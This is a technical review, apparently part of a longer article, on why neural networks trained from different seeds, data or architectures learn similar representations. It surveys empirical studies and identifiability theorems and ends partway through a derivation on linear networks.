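These experiments varied the prompts and the searches, not the model seed. They provide a baseline for comparing seeds, as training two SAEs on one model does. Researchers should repeat the search on each model and count a difference between seeds only if it is larger than the difference between repeated searches. They can also keep only the connections that appear in most searches. Testing a circuit from one seed in a model trained from another is harder, because researchers first have to work out which heads correspond.

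He and colleagues avoided this search problem by testing every subset, but the choice of prompts also adds variation. With 2,048 prompt pairs, chance alone would typically shift a success rate near 90% by about 0.7 percentage points. The best pairs for seeds 49 and 343 passed the 90% threshold by only 0.7 and 0.5 points, so a fresh sample might put either below it. Smaller samples are less reliable, particularly when researchers test many candidate sets and report the best. In their simulations, this procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

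In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models use the same method without first describing either model's method. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer, up to a linear map, to those of its own original or the other model. If the two models use the same method, the original and the other model should each be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer to its own original, the score is 0.

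On the task with Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva compared model families and sizes, not seeds. Their test also relies on linear similarity, so it would probably classify two clock networks that share no frequencies as using different methods.

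## What happens to the similarity when the data, the architecture or the optimiser changes?

Two runs that differ only in seed share their data, architecture, objective and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Their features could be similar because of any of these or a combination, and training with more seeds won't show which. Researchers therefore change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

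Researchers can change a factor, such as network width, in every run and see whether the runs agree more or less with one another. This tests how tightly the factor constrains the result. They can also change it in only one network of each pair and see whether the two still agree, which tests whether the result depends on the factor. The two tests can give different answers. If all runs with a low learning rate reach one solution and all runs with a high rate reach another, runs at the same rate agree perfectly, but runs at different rates do not.

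### The optimiser

Morcos and colleagues compared 200 image classifiers that had the same architecture and were trained on the same small photographs, but with different starting weights and learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update). They used canonical correlations to compute the distance between the eighth layers of every pair, and found five clusters of similar networks, which corresponded to the learning rates. One cluster was very different from the other four, although all the networks fitted the training data about equally well.

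An earlier study had grouped the same networks by their test error and by how well they performed as researchers deleted more of their filters. Its groups matched the five clusters almost perfectly, so the clusters are not just a product of the similarity measure. Starting weights varied within each cluster, so the learning rate affected this layer more than the seed did. But the experiment didn't compare types of optimiser or show which features differed between clusters.

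*From Plato to Aristotle* reports a cleaner test on linear autoencoders, which compress each input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. If the first matrix doubles one entry of the compressed code and the second halves it, the reconstruction is unchanged. The second matrix can undo any invertible linear map of the code in the same way, so the data cannot determine which version of the code a run learns. Each run had its own training sample, and two runs counted as agreeing if their CKA was at least 0.99. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed at any sample size, and none of 500 agreed in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay or very small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably once each run had at least 4,096 examples.

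In this case, the training procedure determines whether runs agree, and more data cannot replace it. The effect was weaker in deep image classifiers. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs showed neighbour agreement in the nine coordinates that feed the classifier's output, even without weight decay. The researchers had expected agreement to be unreliable under those conditions. Weight decay still brought the distances closer together. Bali and colleagues found that it also made attention heads more stable in language models.

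### The architecture

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter of the standard size to seven times it, and found that wider networks were more similar to one another. To keep the comparison fair, they sampled 128 filters from the final layer of every network. The wider networks were also more accurate, and accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with the distance between networks, so it isn't clear whether width increases agreement directly or by producing better solutions. Brown and colleagues found that the match between individual neurons hardly changed with width, so wider networks may agree more closely up to a linear map without agreeing more closely neuron by neuron.

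Researchers can find out what an architecture contributes before training by comparing untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) did this for 14 language models from eight families, using 800 reasoning problems.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of the five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Untrained networks can score this highly because random weights roughly preserve similarities between inputs. Suppose a layer has d neurons, each with independent random weights w of mean 0 and variance 1. For two inputs x and x′, the average of (w·x)(w·x′) over the neurons is close to x·x′, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. A second random layer gives nearly the same average, although none of its neurons match the first layer's. CKA compares only these similarities, so it gives the two layers a high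 score.

A high CKA between trained models is therefore not enough to show that training made them similar. Usama and Chang go further and conclude that learning makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. But the 14 models were trained on different data, which could not affect them before training, so some of the fall from 0.864 to 0.612 may come from the differences in data rather than from learning itself. Models that differ only in their seed might not show the same fall.

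The trained image classifiers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* mostly resembled each other rather than untrained networks, whereas the residue explanation implies that trained networks should still resemble untrained ones. At least in those networks, training seems to replace one shared geometry with another. Averaging across layers can also hide differences between them. Usama and Chang's trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers, higher than the overall figure for untrained models.

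The answer also depends on how similarity is measured. Untrained networks matched better than trained ones in most of Brown and colleagues' neuron comparisons, but worse in Dravid and colleagues'.

### Numbers in different language models

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) also tests the effect of architecture, by training language models of different designs on the same data and examining how they represent numbers. Each number token has an embedding, the list of values that the model looks up when it reads the token. From one number to the next, these values follow repeating waves, including strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it carries information about the last digit.

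The peaks appeared in transformers, in language models with other architectures and in classical word embeddings, which are much simpler. These models have little in common except that they were trained on human text, so regularities in how people write numbers are a likely cause.

But networks that share a peak can still differ in the geometry of their embeddings. The researchers also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder, such as its remainder when divided by 10, from its embedding. The classifier succeeded on transformers and on linear recurrent networks, which update their memory linearly, after these networks had trained on 10 billion tokens. It did no better than chance on LSTMs, an older recurrent design, even though they were trained on the same data and had stronger peaks.

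The mathematics of the peaks explains how this can happen. The strength of a peak at period 10 depends only on the average embedding for each last digit:

Σₙ eₙ exp(−2πin/10) = Σᵣ exp(−2πir/10) · (sum of eₙ over all n ending in r)

Here eₙ is the embedding of the number n, and r runs over the ten digits. The averages can be far apart even if the individual embeddings are too scattered for a linear classifier to separate. In this case the data seems to be enough to produce the peaks, while the architecture affects whether the classes separate. LSTMs passed the test when the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The choice of optimiser made no difference to the peaks in transformers and linear recurrent networks.

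### The data and the objective

The labels in a dataset affect similarity more in later layers than in early ones. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on correctly labelled photographs and five on the same photographs with random labels. The second five all had the same random labels, which they could learn only by memorising them. In early layers, the networks were as similar to each other in one group as in the other. In later layers, the networks with true labels were much more similar to each other than the networks with random labels were. The networks with random labels were no more similar to each other there than to the networks with true labels.

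Early layers can agree across networks without meaningful labels, so the images, architecture and optimiser must be enough to produce this agreement. For later layers to agree, there must also be a real pattern linking images to labels. In the output layer, networks trained on true labels agreed almost perfectly with one another on the training images, as did networks trained on meaningless labels, but only those trained on true labels agreed on new images.

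Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, studied models whose training datasets or tasks overlapped to different degrees. Both kinds of overlap were associated with more similar representations, and combining them had the strongest effect.

How often an item appears in the training data may also affect the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Their representations were more similar for common English words than for rare ones. This fitted a simple statistical model in which each representation of a word contains noise proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. But common words also differ from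 rare ones in length and meaning, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes how often the same word appears.

*From Plato to Aristotle* tested the effect of changing the training objective, using two forms of contrastive learning, which brings representations of related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart. In an idealised model whose best solution could be computed exactly, two learners with different contrastive objectives ranked all the distances between inputs in the same order once they had enough data, although the distances themselves differed. But among real image networks trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs with different objectives failed the test of agreement even on nearest neighbours, so the idealised result is a poor guide to ordinary training.

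### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when their architectures, objectives and types of data differ. A vision model and a language model have few training choices in common. If their representations are still similar, no particular architecture or dataset can be necessary for the similarity.

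*Representational Convergence is not One Thing* sets out the theoretical argument, which starts from contrastive learners. Under suitable conditions, the dot product of two items' representations approaches their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

f(a)·f(b) ≈ log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

Suppose guitars and amplifiers each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%. If they were independent, they would appear together in only 0.01%, so the logarithm of the ratio is log(0.005/0.0001), or about 3.9. If captions mention them exactly as often as photographs show them, a learner trained on captions and one trained on photographs should reach the same value. The argument therefore assumes that images and text both preserve the relevant information about the world, but real captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

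Huh and colleagues gave matching images and captions to vision and language models and found that more capable models shared more nearest neighbours. Bangachev and colleagues point out that this trend was very weak when Huh and colleagues measured similarity with CKA.

Usama and Chang compared 14 models and found that, overall, their representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The difference was clear for science and common misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The overall result is evidence against the idea that agreement indicates correctness, because if models converge by representing the world correctly, we might expect them to agree most on problems they can solve.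 But the results vary too much between subjects to rule the idea out.

### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Some representations had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, so their similarity could be large by chance. They calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after correcting for chance by shuffling the inputs.

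| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. The study that proposed it found that models did not agree on the distances even between neighbours.

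You et al. objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. Their global measure, the shortest tree of links joining all the inputs, also ignores exact distances, and it still trended upward after calibration. But *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but their number had no clear trend with model size. The tree measure therefore adds little evidence of global convergence.

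*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, also challenges the calibration. Like Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, and they repeated that search after each shuffle. The chance level of CKA depends on the layers:

chance CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

n is the number of inputs, and PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions carry a substantial part of a layer's variance. A shuffled search tends to pick the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

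Suppose the best real score is 0.50 for a small model and 0.55 for a large one, and the chance level at the layers that produce these scores is 0.10 in both models. Calibration at those layers gives 0.44 and 0.50, so similarity increases with size. Now suppose another layer in the large model, which did not produce the best score, has a chance level of 0.25. The shuffled search uses 0.25 as the threshold, so the large model's score becomes (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.40. This is below the small model's 0.44, so the trend reverses.

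The paper measured the trend in four families of language model. Each number is the average rank correlation between CKA and model size for the best pair of layers.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend weakened or reversed in the families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction in all four families. Gröger and colleagues' correction is still a sound way to test whether a best score exceeds chance, but it can distort comparisons between model sizes.

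This leaves global convergence unproven. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, which the researchers had not expected. The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed for both CKA and nearest neighbours, so even the neighbour result is not fully secure.

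The same paper measured how neighbour agreement changes as the set of test images grows, which makes the test stricter. When the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 91%, from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap fell by roughly 58% between pairs of vision models, and by only about 4% between Pythia models that differed only in seed. Agreement between seeds therefore extends to much finer distinctions than agreement between different kinds of model, so evidence about one is a poor substitute for evidence about the other.

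| Factor varied | Effect on similarity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Image classifiers form clusters by learning rate | Fairly strong, with 200 networks and two kinds of measurement, but only one architecture and dataset |
| Weight decay or size of starting weights | Can decide whether linear autoencoders agree on distances | Strong for linear autoencoders, limited for deep networks |
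| Width | Wider image classifiers agree more up to a linear map | Moderate, because accuracy also rises |
| Training, compared with none | Lowers average CKA between different language models | Weak as evidence about the cause, because the training data also differs |
| Architecture, with the same data | Number embeddings share peaks but not always separable classes | Moderate, but limited to numbers |
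| True or random labels | True labels increase agreement in later layers only | Fairly strong, though from one dataset |
| Overlap in data or task | More overlap goes with more similarity | Moderate |
| Word frequency | Models agree more about common words | Suggestive, because common words differ in other ways |
| Contrastive objective | Different objectives lead to different neighbours | Moderate, with all 64 pairs failing the test but only one type of image network |
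| Vision or language model | Some shared neighbours, increasing with capability | Fairly strong for neighbours on small test sets, unresolved for overall geometry |

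## Why would a task and its data force the same features?

Runs that differ only in seed have the same task and data. If few networks of a given design can solve that task, any two successful runs must resemble each other, regardless of how training proceeded. How much of the similarity this explains depends on how tightly the task restricts the solutions, and several theorems give partial answers.

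### From equal probabilities to a linear map

A representation is identifiable if the data and training objective determine it up to a stated class of transformations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved an identifiability result for a family of models that includes ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2.

These models all end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a final representation f(x), a list of M numbers. Each possible output y, such as a class or a next token, has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The model scores each output by the inner product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

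p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(k))

The sum runs over every possible output k. Now suppose that models A and B give the same probabilities for every input.

1. In either model, divide the probability of output i by that of output j. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels.
2. Take the logarithm, which leaves log[p(i|x)/p(j|x)] = f(x)·(g(i) − g(j)).
3. The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Repeat this for M pairs of outputs, and make the differences g(i) − g(j) the columns of a matrix G_A for one model and G_B for the other. Then G_Aᵀ f_A(x) = G_Bᵀ f_B(x).
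4. If G_A has an inverse, f_A(x) = (G_Aᵀ)⁻¹ G_Bᵀ f_B(x).

The matrix in the last line depends only on the outputs' lists, so it is the same for every input. The two representations are therefore related by a linear map, even though each is a highly non-linear function of the input.

For example, let M be 2 and let the classes be cat, dog and car. Model A's lists for them are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and model B's are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both models give a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for car. The log ratios of cat and dog to car are log 6 = 1.79 and log 3 = 1.10, so A's representation must be (1.79, 1.10). In B, twice the first entry must be 1.79 and the two entries must add up to 1.10, so the representation is (0.90, 0.20). For every photograph, B's first entry is half of A's first entry, and B's second entry is A's second entry minus half of A's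 first.

Step 4 needs M differences in independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting this condition takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. If the only classes were cat and car, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and the second entry of A's representation could be anything. Language models meet the condition easily. For example, GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 entries in the final representation.

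Many image classifiers have too few classes for their output probabilities to fix every direction in the layer just before the output. The ten-class classifiers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* had 64 neurons in that layer. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences between class scores, so equal output probabilities would fix at most nine of the 64 directions. This fits the paper's finding that the shared part of the layer had about ten dimensions.

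The theorem doesn't conflict with Dong and colleagues' proof that accuracy leaves the representation open, because their construction changes the probabilities.

Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction by training two small networks on an artificial task with 18 classes and a two-dimensional final representation. The canonical correlation between the networks rose almost to its maximum. For networks that matched the top and bottom halves of small photographs, the correlation rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. They also compared four published GPT-2 models and found that the models agreed better at the last layer than at three earlier ones. The GPT-2 result is only loosely connected to the theorem, though, because the models differ in size and the theorem does not cover the earlier layers.

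### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Two trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee that the networks' representations nearly match up to a linear transformation. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

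In this construction, each class's list is an arrow from the origin, and the inputs of that class form a cluster near its arrow. The second model has the same arrows but assigns them to different classes, so each cluster moves to its class's new arrow. Lengthening the arrows makes both models more confident in the same answers. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

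Two models can have a very small KL divergence and still differ widely in the log ratios used to prove the linear map, because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a truck a probability of one in a million for "horse" and one in a billion for "ship", and the other model swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.000007, but the log ratio of horse to ship is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other.

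Two networks that do modular addition could have nearly the same outputs even though no linear map could predict one representation from the other. When the right answer is 17, a clock network that used only frequency 5 would rank 62 just below it, and one that used only frequency 1 would rank 16 and 18 just below it. If both networks scaled up their scores enough, each would give 17 nearly all of the probability.

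Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged clusters in practice. They trained a ResNet-18 twice on photographs in ten classes, with a two-dimensional final representation. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The two runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was just 0.55.

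This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem. The two runs had similar losses, but their KL divergence was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not similar. Two dimensions also force ten classes into a ring, whose order can differ between runs. In nine or more dimensions, all ten clusters can be equally far apart, and swapping them is then only a rotation. The theorem applies only when there are more classes than dimensions, which for ten classes means at most nine dimensions. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks with wider final layers rearrange their clusters.

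The same paper defines a distance between models that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares log-probabilities, so unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the final representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in the representation. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0007 for 768 entries. Even with two entries, the pair of ResNets had a distance of about 1.55, well above the limit of 0.25.

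Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved a similar guarantee for a distance based on logits, the scores that go into the softmax. A small KL divergence can also bound this distance if no probability is too close to zero, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. They then trained student networks to imitate a teacher. Students trained with KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained with the logit distance kept more of those concepts.

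A low loss therefore constrains the final representation much less than exact equality would. Language models can have the same problem, because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

### Earlier layers, and the rotation that remains

Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies only to the last representation, which the model converts to scores with a linear step. Nelson and colleagues proved an approximate result for earlier layers, whose effect on the output is non-linear. They assume that the runs produce the same outputs and that the later layers hardly distort distances, stretching or shrinking small ones by a factor of at most 1 + L.

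If L were zero, distances at the earlier layer would match distances between the outputs, which are the same in both runs. Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. For larger L, the error that remains after aligning the two sets is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). Because of the square root, L must be very small to keep this bound small. The expression is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

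To test this, the researchers trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits with a modified ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a number α instead of setting them to zero. When α is 1, the network is linear. A smaller α lets the three-layer decoder distort distances more, by a factor of up to 1/α³. Runs agreed more closely when there was less distortion, as the theorem predicts. Large networks are harder to check, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test. A classifier also has a reason to violate it, because its later layers should bring different photographs of cats together.

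Even where the theorem holds, two runs can still differ by a rotation, which can mix two features in every neuron. Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove some of this ambiguity. It first rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which reduces any remaining linear difference between runs to a rotation. Then it looks for the axes along which the activations are as independent as possible. For instance, if two independent features are each spread evenly over a range, plotting them against each other gives a square, and a rotated copy gives a tilted square. ICA turns both squares upright, but it can't determine the order or signs of the axes. It can't find the rotation at all if the data are Gaussian, because the rescaled cloud is round and looks the same from every angle.

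Nelson and colleagues proved that if two runs nearly agree up to a linear map, then after ICA they nearly agree up to reordering and sign changes. They applied ICA to each model's activations separately and measured the remaining error as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair of runs | Reordering only | After ICA | Best fitted rotation | Share of the gap closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
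| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. In all four pairs of models, ICA found axes that the two models partly share, which is evidence that the activations themselves favour some directions. But ICA closed only a quarter of the gap for the language model, so most of the rotation there is still unexplained.

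All of this concerns what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, meaning that every run learns the same thing. Structural identifiability is stronger and requires every run to recover the actual factors that produced the data, such as an object's position and size. If it held, features would recur because they correspond to something in the world. The proof requires the factors to be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data to nearly preserve distances, and the model to reconstruct its inputs perfectly. These conditions are plausible for simple computer-generated images, but nobody has shown that they hold for text. On such images, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder separated the factors about as well as specialised methods did.

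### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

In 2024, Cao and Yamins proposed a more general principle, which they called contravariance. For networks of a fixed size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike. Yamins and Nayebi describe this as an informal philosophical idea because it doesn't define task difficulty or the size of a set of solutions.

Even if a task has only a few solutions, they could have nothing in common. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, points out that a few very different solutions can be more varied than many nearly identical ones.

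Yamins and Nayebi's theorems avoid this objection because they use specific properties of networks instead of counting solutions. Yamins and Nayebi call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus an offset converts one network's summed inputs into the other's without losing information. Strong alignment requires each neuron to match a neuron in the other network, up to a scale factor.

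The theorem on matching neurons covers only neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron, or "axis", is used if its summed input is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. A neuron whose summed input is always positive passes that input on unchanged, so the next layer could absorb it. A neuron whose summed input is always negative always outputs zero. Two neurons that switch on at the same boundary count as one.

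The difficulty of the task enters through a budget, m(ε). This is the smallest number of used neurons in the layer with which any network of the same overall design can bring the loss down to ε. If networks A and B are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and A has a loss of at most ε, then

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d

where AxisAlign is the share of A's neurons in the earlier layer that have an exact partner in B, and d is that layer's width in A.

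If a task requires 80 of the 100 neurons in a layer, any network that solves it must use at least 80. Each neuron used has its own match in the other network, so at least 80% of the neurons match. If the layer had 400 neurons and the task still required 80, the guarantee would fall to 20%. The guarantee also depends on the loss, because a task that requires 80 neurons for an excellent score might require only 30 for a mediocre one.

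The proof relies on the fact that a linear map can't erase a ReLU's kink without losing information. Suppose network A applies the ReLU to z₁ and z₂, and its next layer adds the results. This sum has a kink at (0, 1) because it increases with z₁ only when z₁ is positive. Suppose B's neurons instead receive z₁ and z₂ rotated by 45 degrees, as (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Near (0, 1), the first is positive and the second is negative, so B's next layer has no kink there. A and B are therefore weakly aligned before the ReLU but not at the next layer.

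Yamins and Nayebi use curvature to give a similar proof for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. In transformers, the result applies to MLP neurons and attention heads, but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, where nothing singles out particular axes.

Real networks are only approximately aligned, so the paper also proves a version with errors:

share matched ≥ m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)²/(κ²d)

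Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the errors of the linear fits at the two layers, ‖W‖ measures the size of B's weights between them, and κ is a positive constant that depends on how close a match has to be. For the layer of 100 units, suppose ‖W‖ is 2, ω₁ is 0.5 and ω₂ is 1. If κ is 0.5, the correction is 0.16 and the guarantee drops from 80% to 64%. If κ is 0.1, the correction is 4 and there is no guarantee. The proof shows only that some positive κ exists, and Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated it for any standard architecture.

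### How agreement could spread to earlier layers

The argument so far requires the networks to be weakly aligned at two successive layers from the start, and that alignment is much of what needs explaining. Yamins and Nayebi's other main result requires agreement only at the end.

Yamins and Nayebi start from an observation by Thobani and colleagues (2025) about image classifiers trained from different seeds. The networks were close to linear agreement just before each nonlinearity, much less so just after it, and close again before the next. Yamins and Nayebi call this pattern "zippering". They interpret this as each nonlinearity adding variation specific to the seed, which the following weights suppress.

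The zippering theorem works backwards through the layers. Each entry in a layer is a weighted sum of ReLUs applied to functions computed in lower layers. If two networks agree at the last layer, their weighted sums there represent the same function. When neither sum contains redundant terms, the terms must match one by one, so the neurons in the layer below also match. The same argument then applies to that layer, and so on towards the input. Equal output probabilities would give the agreement needed at the last layer, since they determine the differences between the output scores.

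Redundant parts would break the argument. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so a network can contain layers that only copy their input. If two networks had such layers at different depths, their outputs would agree but their internal layers wouldn't line up. Yamins and Nayebi therefore assume minimal networks, in which no neuron in a layer duplicates what others do. They prove that the remaining exceptions have probability zero if weights are drawn evenly from all possible values. Training doesn't draw weights that way, and they leave open whether it favours the exceptions. The result is very recent, from August 2026. Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with helping to find key steps in the zippering proofs, which they say they verified themselves.

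With a small error e at the last layer, the guarantee for an earlier layer becomes

share matched ≥ 1 − e²Q²/((1 − θ)²d)

where θ is the accuracy required of a match, and Q is the product of the factors by which the error can grow at each step back. Let e be 0.1, θ be 0.9 and d be 100, and suppose that the error can double at each step. The guaranteed share is 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back, there is no guarantee at all. Unless the last layers agree extremely well or errors hardly grow, the theorem has little force in networks with dozens of layers.

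### Do large networks meet the conditions?

Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that this doesn't rule out minimality, because the relevant comparison is between m(ε) and the width of a layer. They guess that the ratio of m(ε) to width is often moderate or high. Recognising a thousand kinds of object is a broad task for a layer with a few hundred units, and larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra capacity.

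The evidence from scaling is weaker than it looks because scaling experiments measure only the networks that training produces, while the budget depends on whether a narrower layer could work in some possible network. Such a network could exist even if ordinary training never produces one. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating the budget by pruning neurons or retraining with narrower layers, but they haven't done so.

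Results on GPT-2 suggest that the ratio may be low. Predicting text is a hard task, yet only about 1% to 6% of GPT-2's MLP neurons have close counterparts across seeds. Many of those also have near-duplicates in the same model, so the networks are far from minimal. If Nandan and colleagues are right that the other neurons barely affect the predictions, this fits the theorem rather well, because the task would need only a small share of each layer, and those would be the neurons that recur. But the theorem would then guarantee very little for most neurons.

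There is some direct evidence that harder tasks increase agreement. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more similar across seeds, even as their weights became more different. This supports contravariance in what the networks compute, but it doesn't show that individual neurons match.

The effect of width is harder to explain by constraints from the task and data. A wider network can generally compute everything a narrower one can, so it should have at least as many solutions. Yet when Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from twenty seeds at each of five widths on a simple artificial task, the wider networks had more similar output probabilities and representations across seeds. Morcos and colleagues had seen the same trend in image classifiers. If widening a network adds solutions and the runs still become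 more alike, training must reach some solutions more often than others.

The linear autoencoders in *From Plato to Aristotle* separate the influence of the task and data from that of the training method more cleanly. Many codes solve their task equally well. Different runs agreed on one geometry when trained with weight decay, but not when trained with plain gradient descent, even with unlimited data.

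## Why would training choose the same solution among many that fit?

Even when a task determines exactly which function a network must compute, many sets of weights can compute it. Some of them represent the inputs very differently, so two runs will learn similar features only if training leads both to the same kind of solution. Linear networks are useful for studying how this can happen because researchers can solve the equations for their training exactly.

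### Two solutions to one task

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no nonlinear function:

h = W₁x, output = W₂h

Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The task is to multiply the first input by 4 and leave the second unchanged. The product W₂W₁ must therefore equal diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here are two of the infinitely many solutions:

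| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, W₁ | diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 3) |
| Second layer, W₂ | diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1/3) |
| Whole network, W₂W₁ | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) |
| Hidden similarity, W₁ᵀW₁ | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 9) |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 17.1 |

The hidden similarity matrix gives the dot product between the hidden activations of any two inputs, since h·h′ = xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′. The first input affects the hidden layer more than the second in the balanced network, but less in the lopsided one. The linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 25/(√17 · √97), or 0.62, even though the networks give the same output for every input.

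Rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the second layer changes the neurons but leaves the last three rows of the table the same.

### How small weights fix the geometry

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Consider a single path through the network, with a weight a in the first layer and b in the second, whose product must be s. Then

a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2s

which is lowest when a and b both equal √s. The lowest possible total for this task is therefore 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. Solutions with weights off the diagonal cannot do better, and every solution that reaches 10 is the balanced one up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. A small amount of weight decay thus gives every seed nearly the same geometry, but leaves the individual neurons open.

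Gradient descent can reach the same geometry without weight decay if the starting weights are small. With very small steps, the two weights change at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

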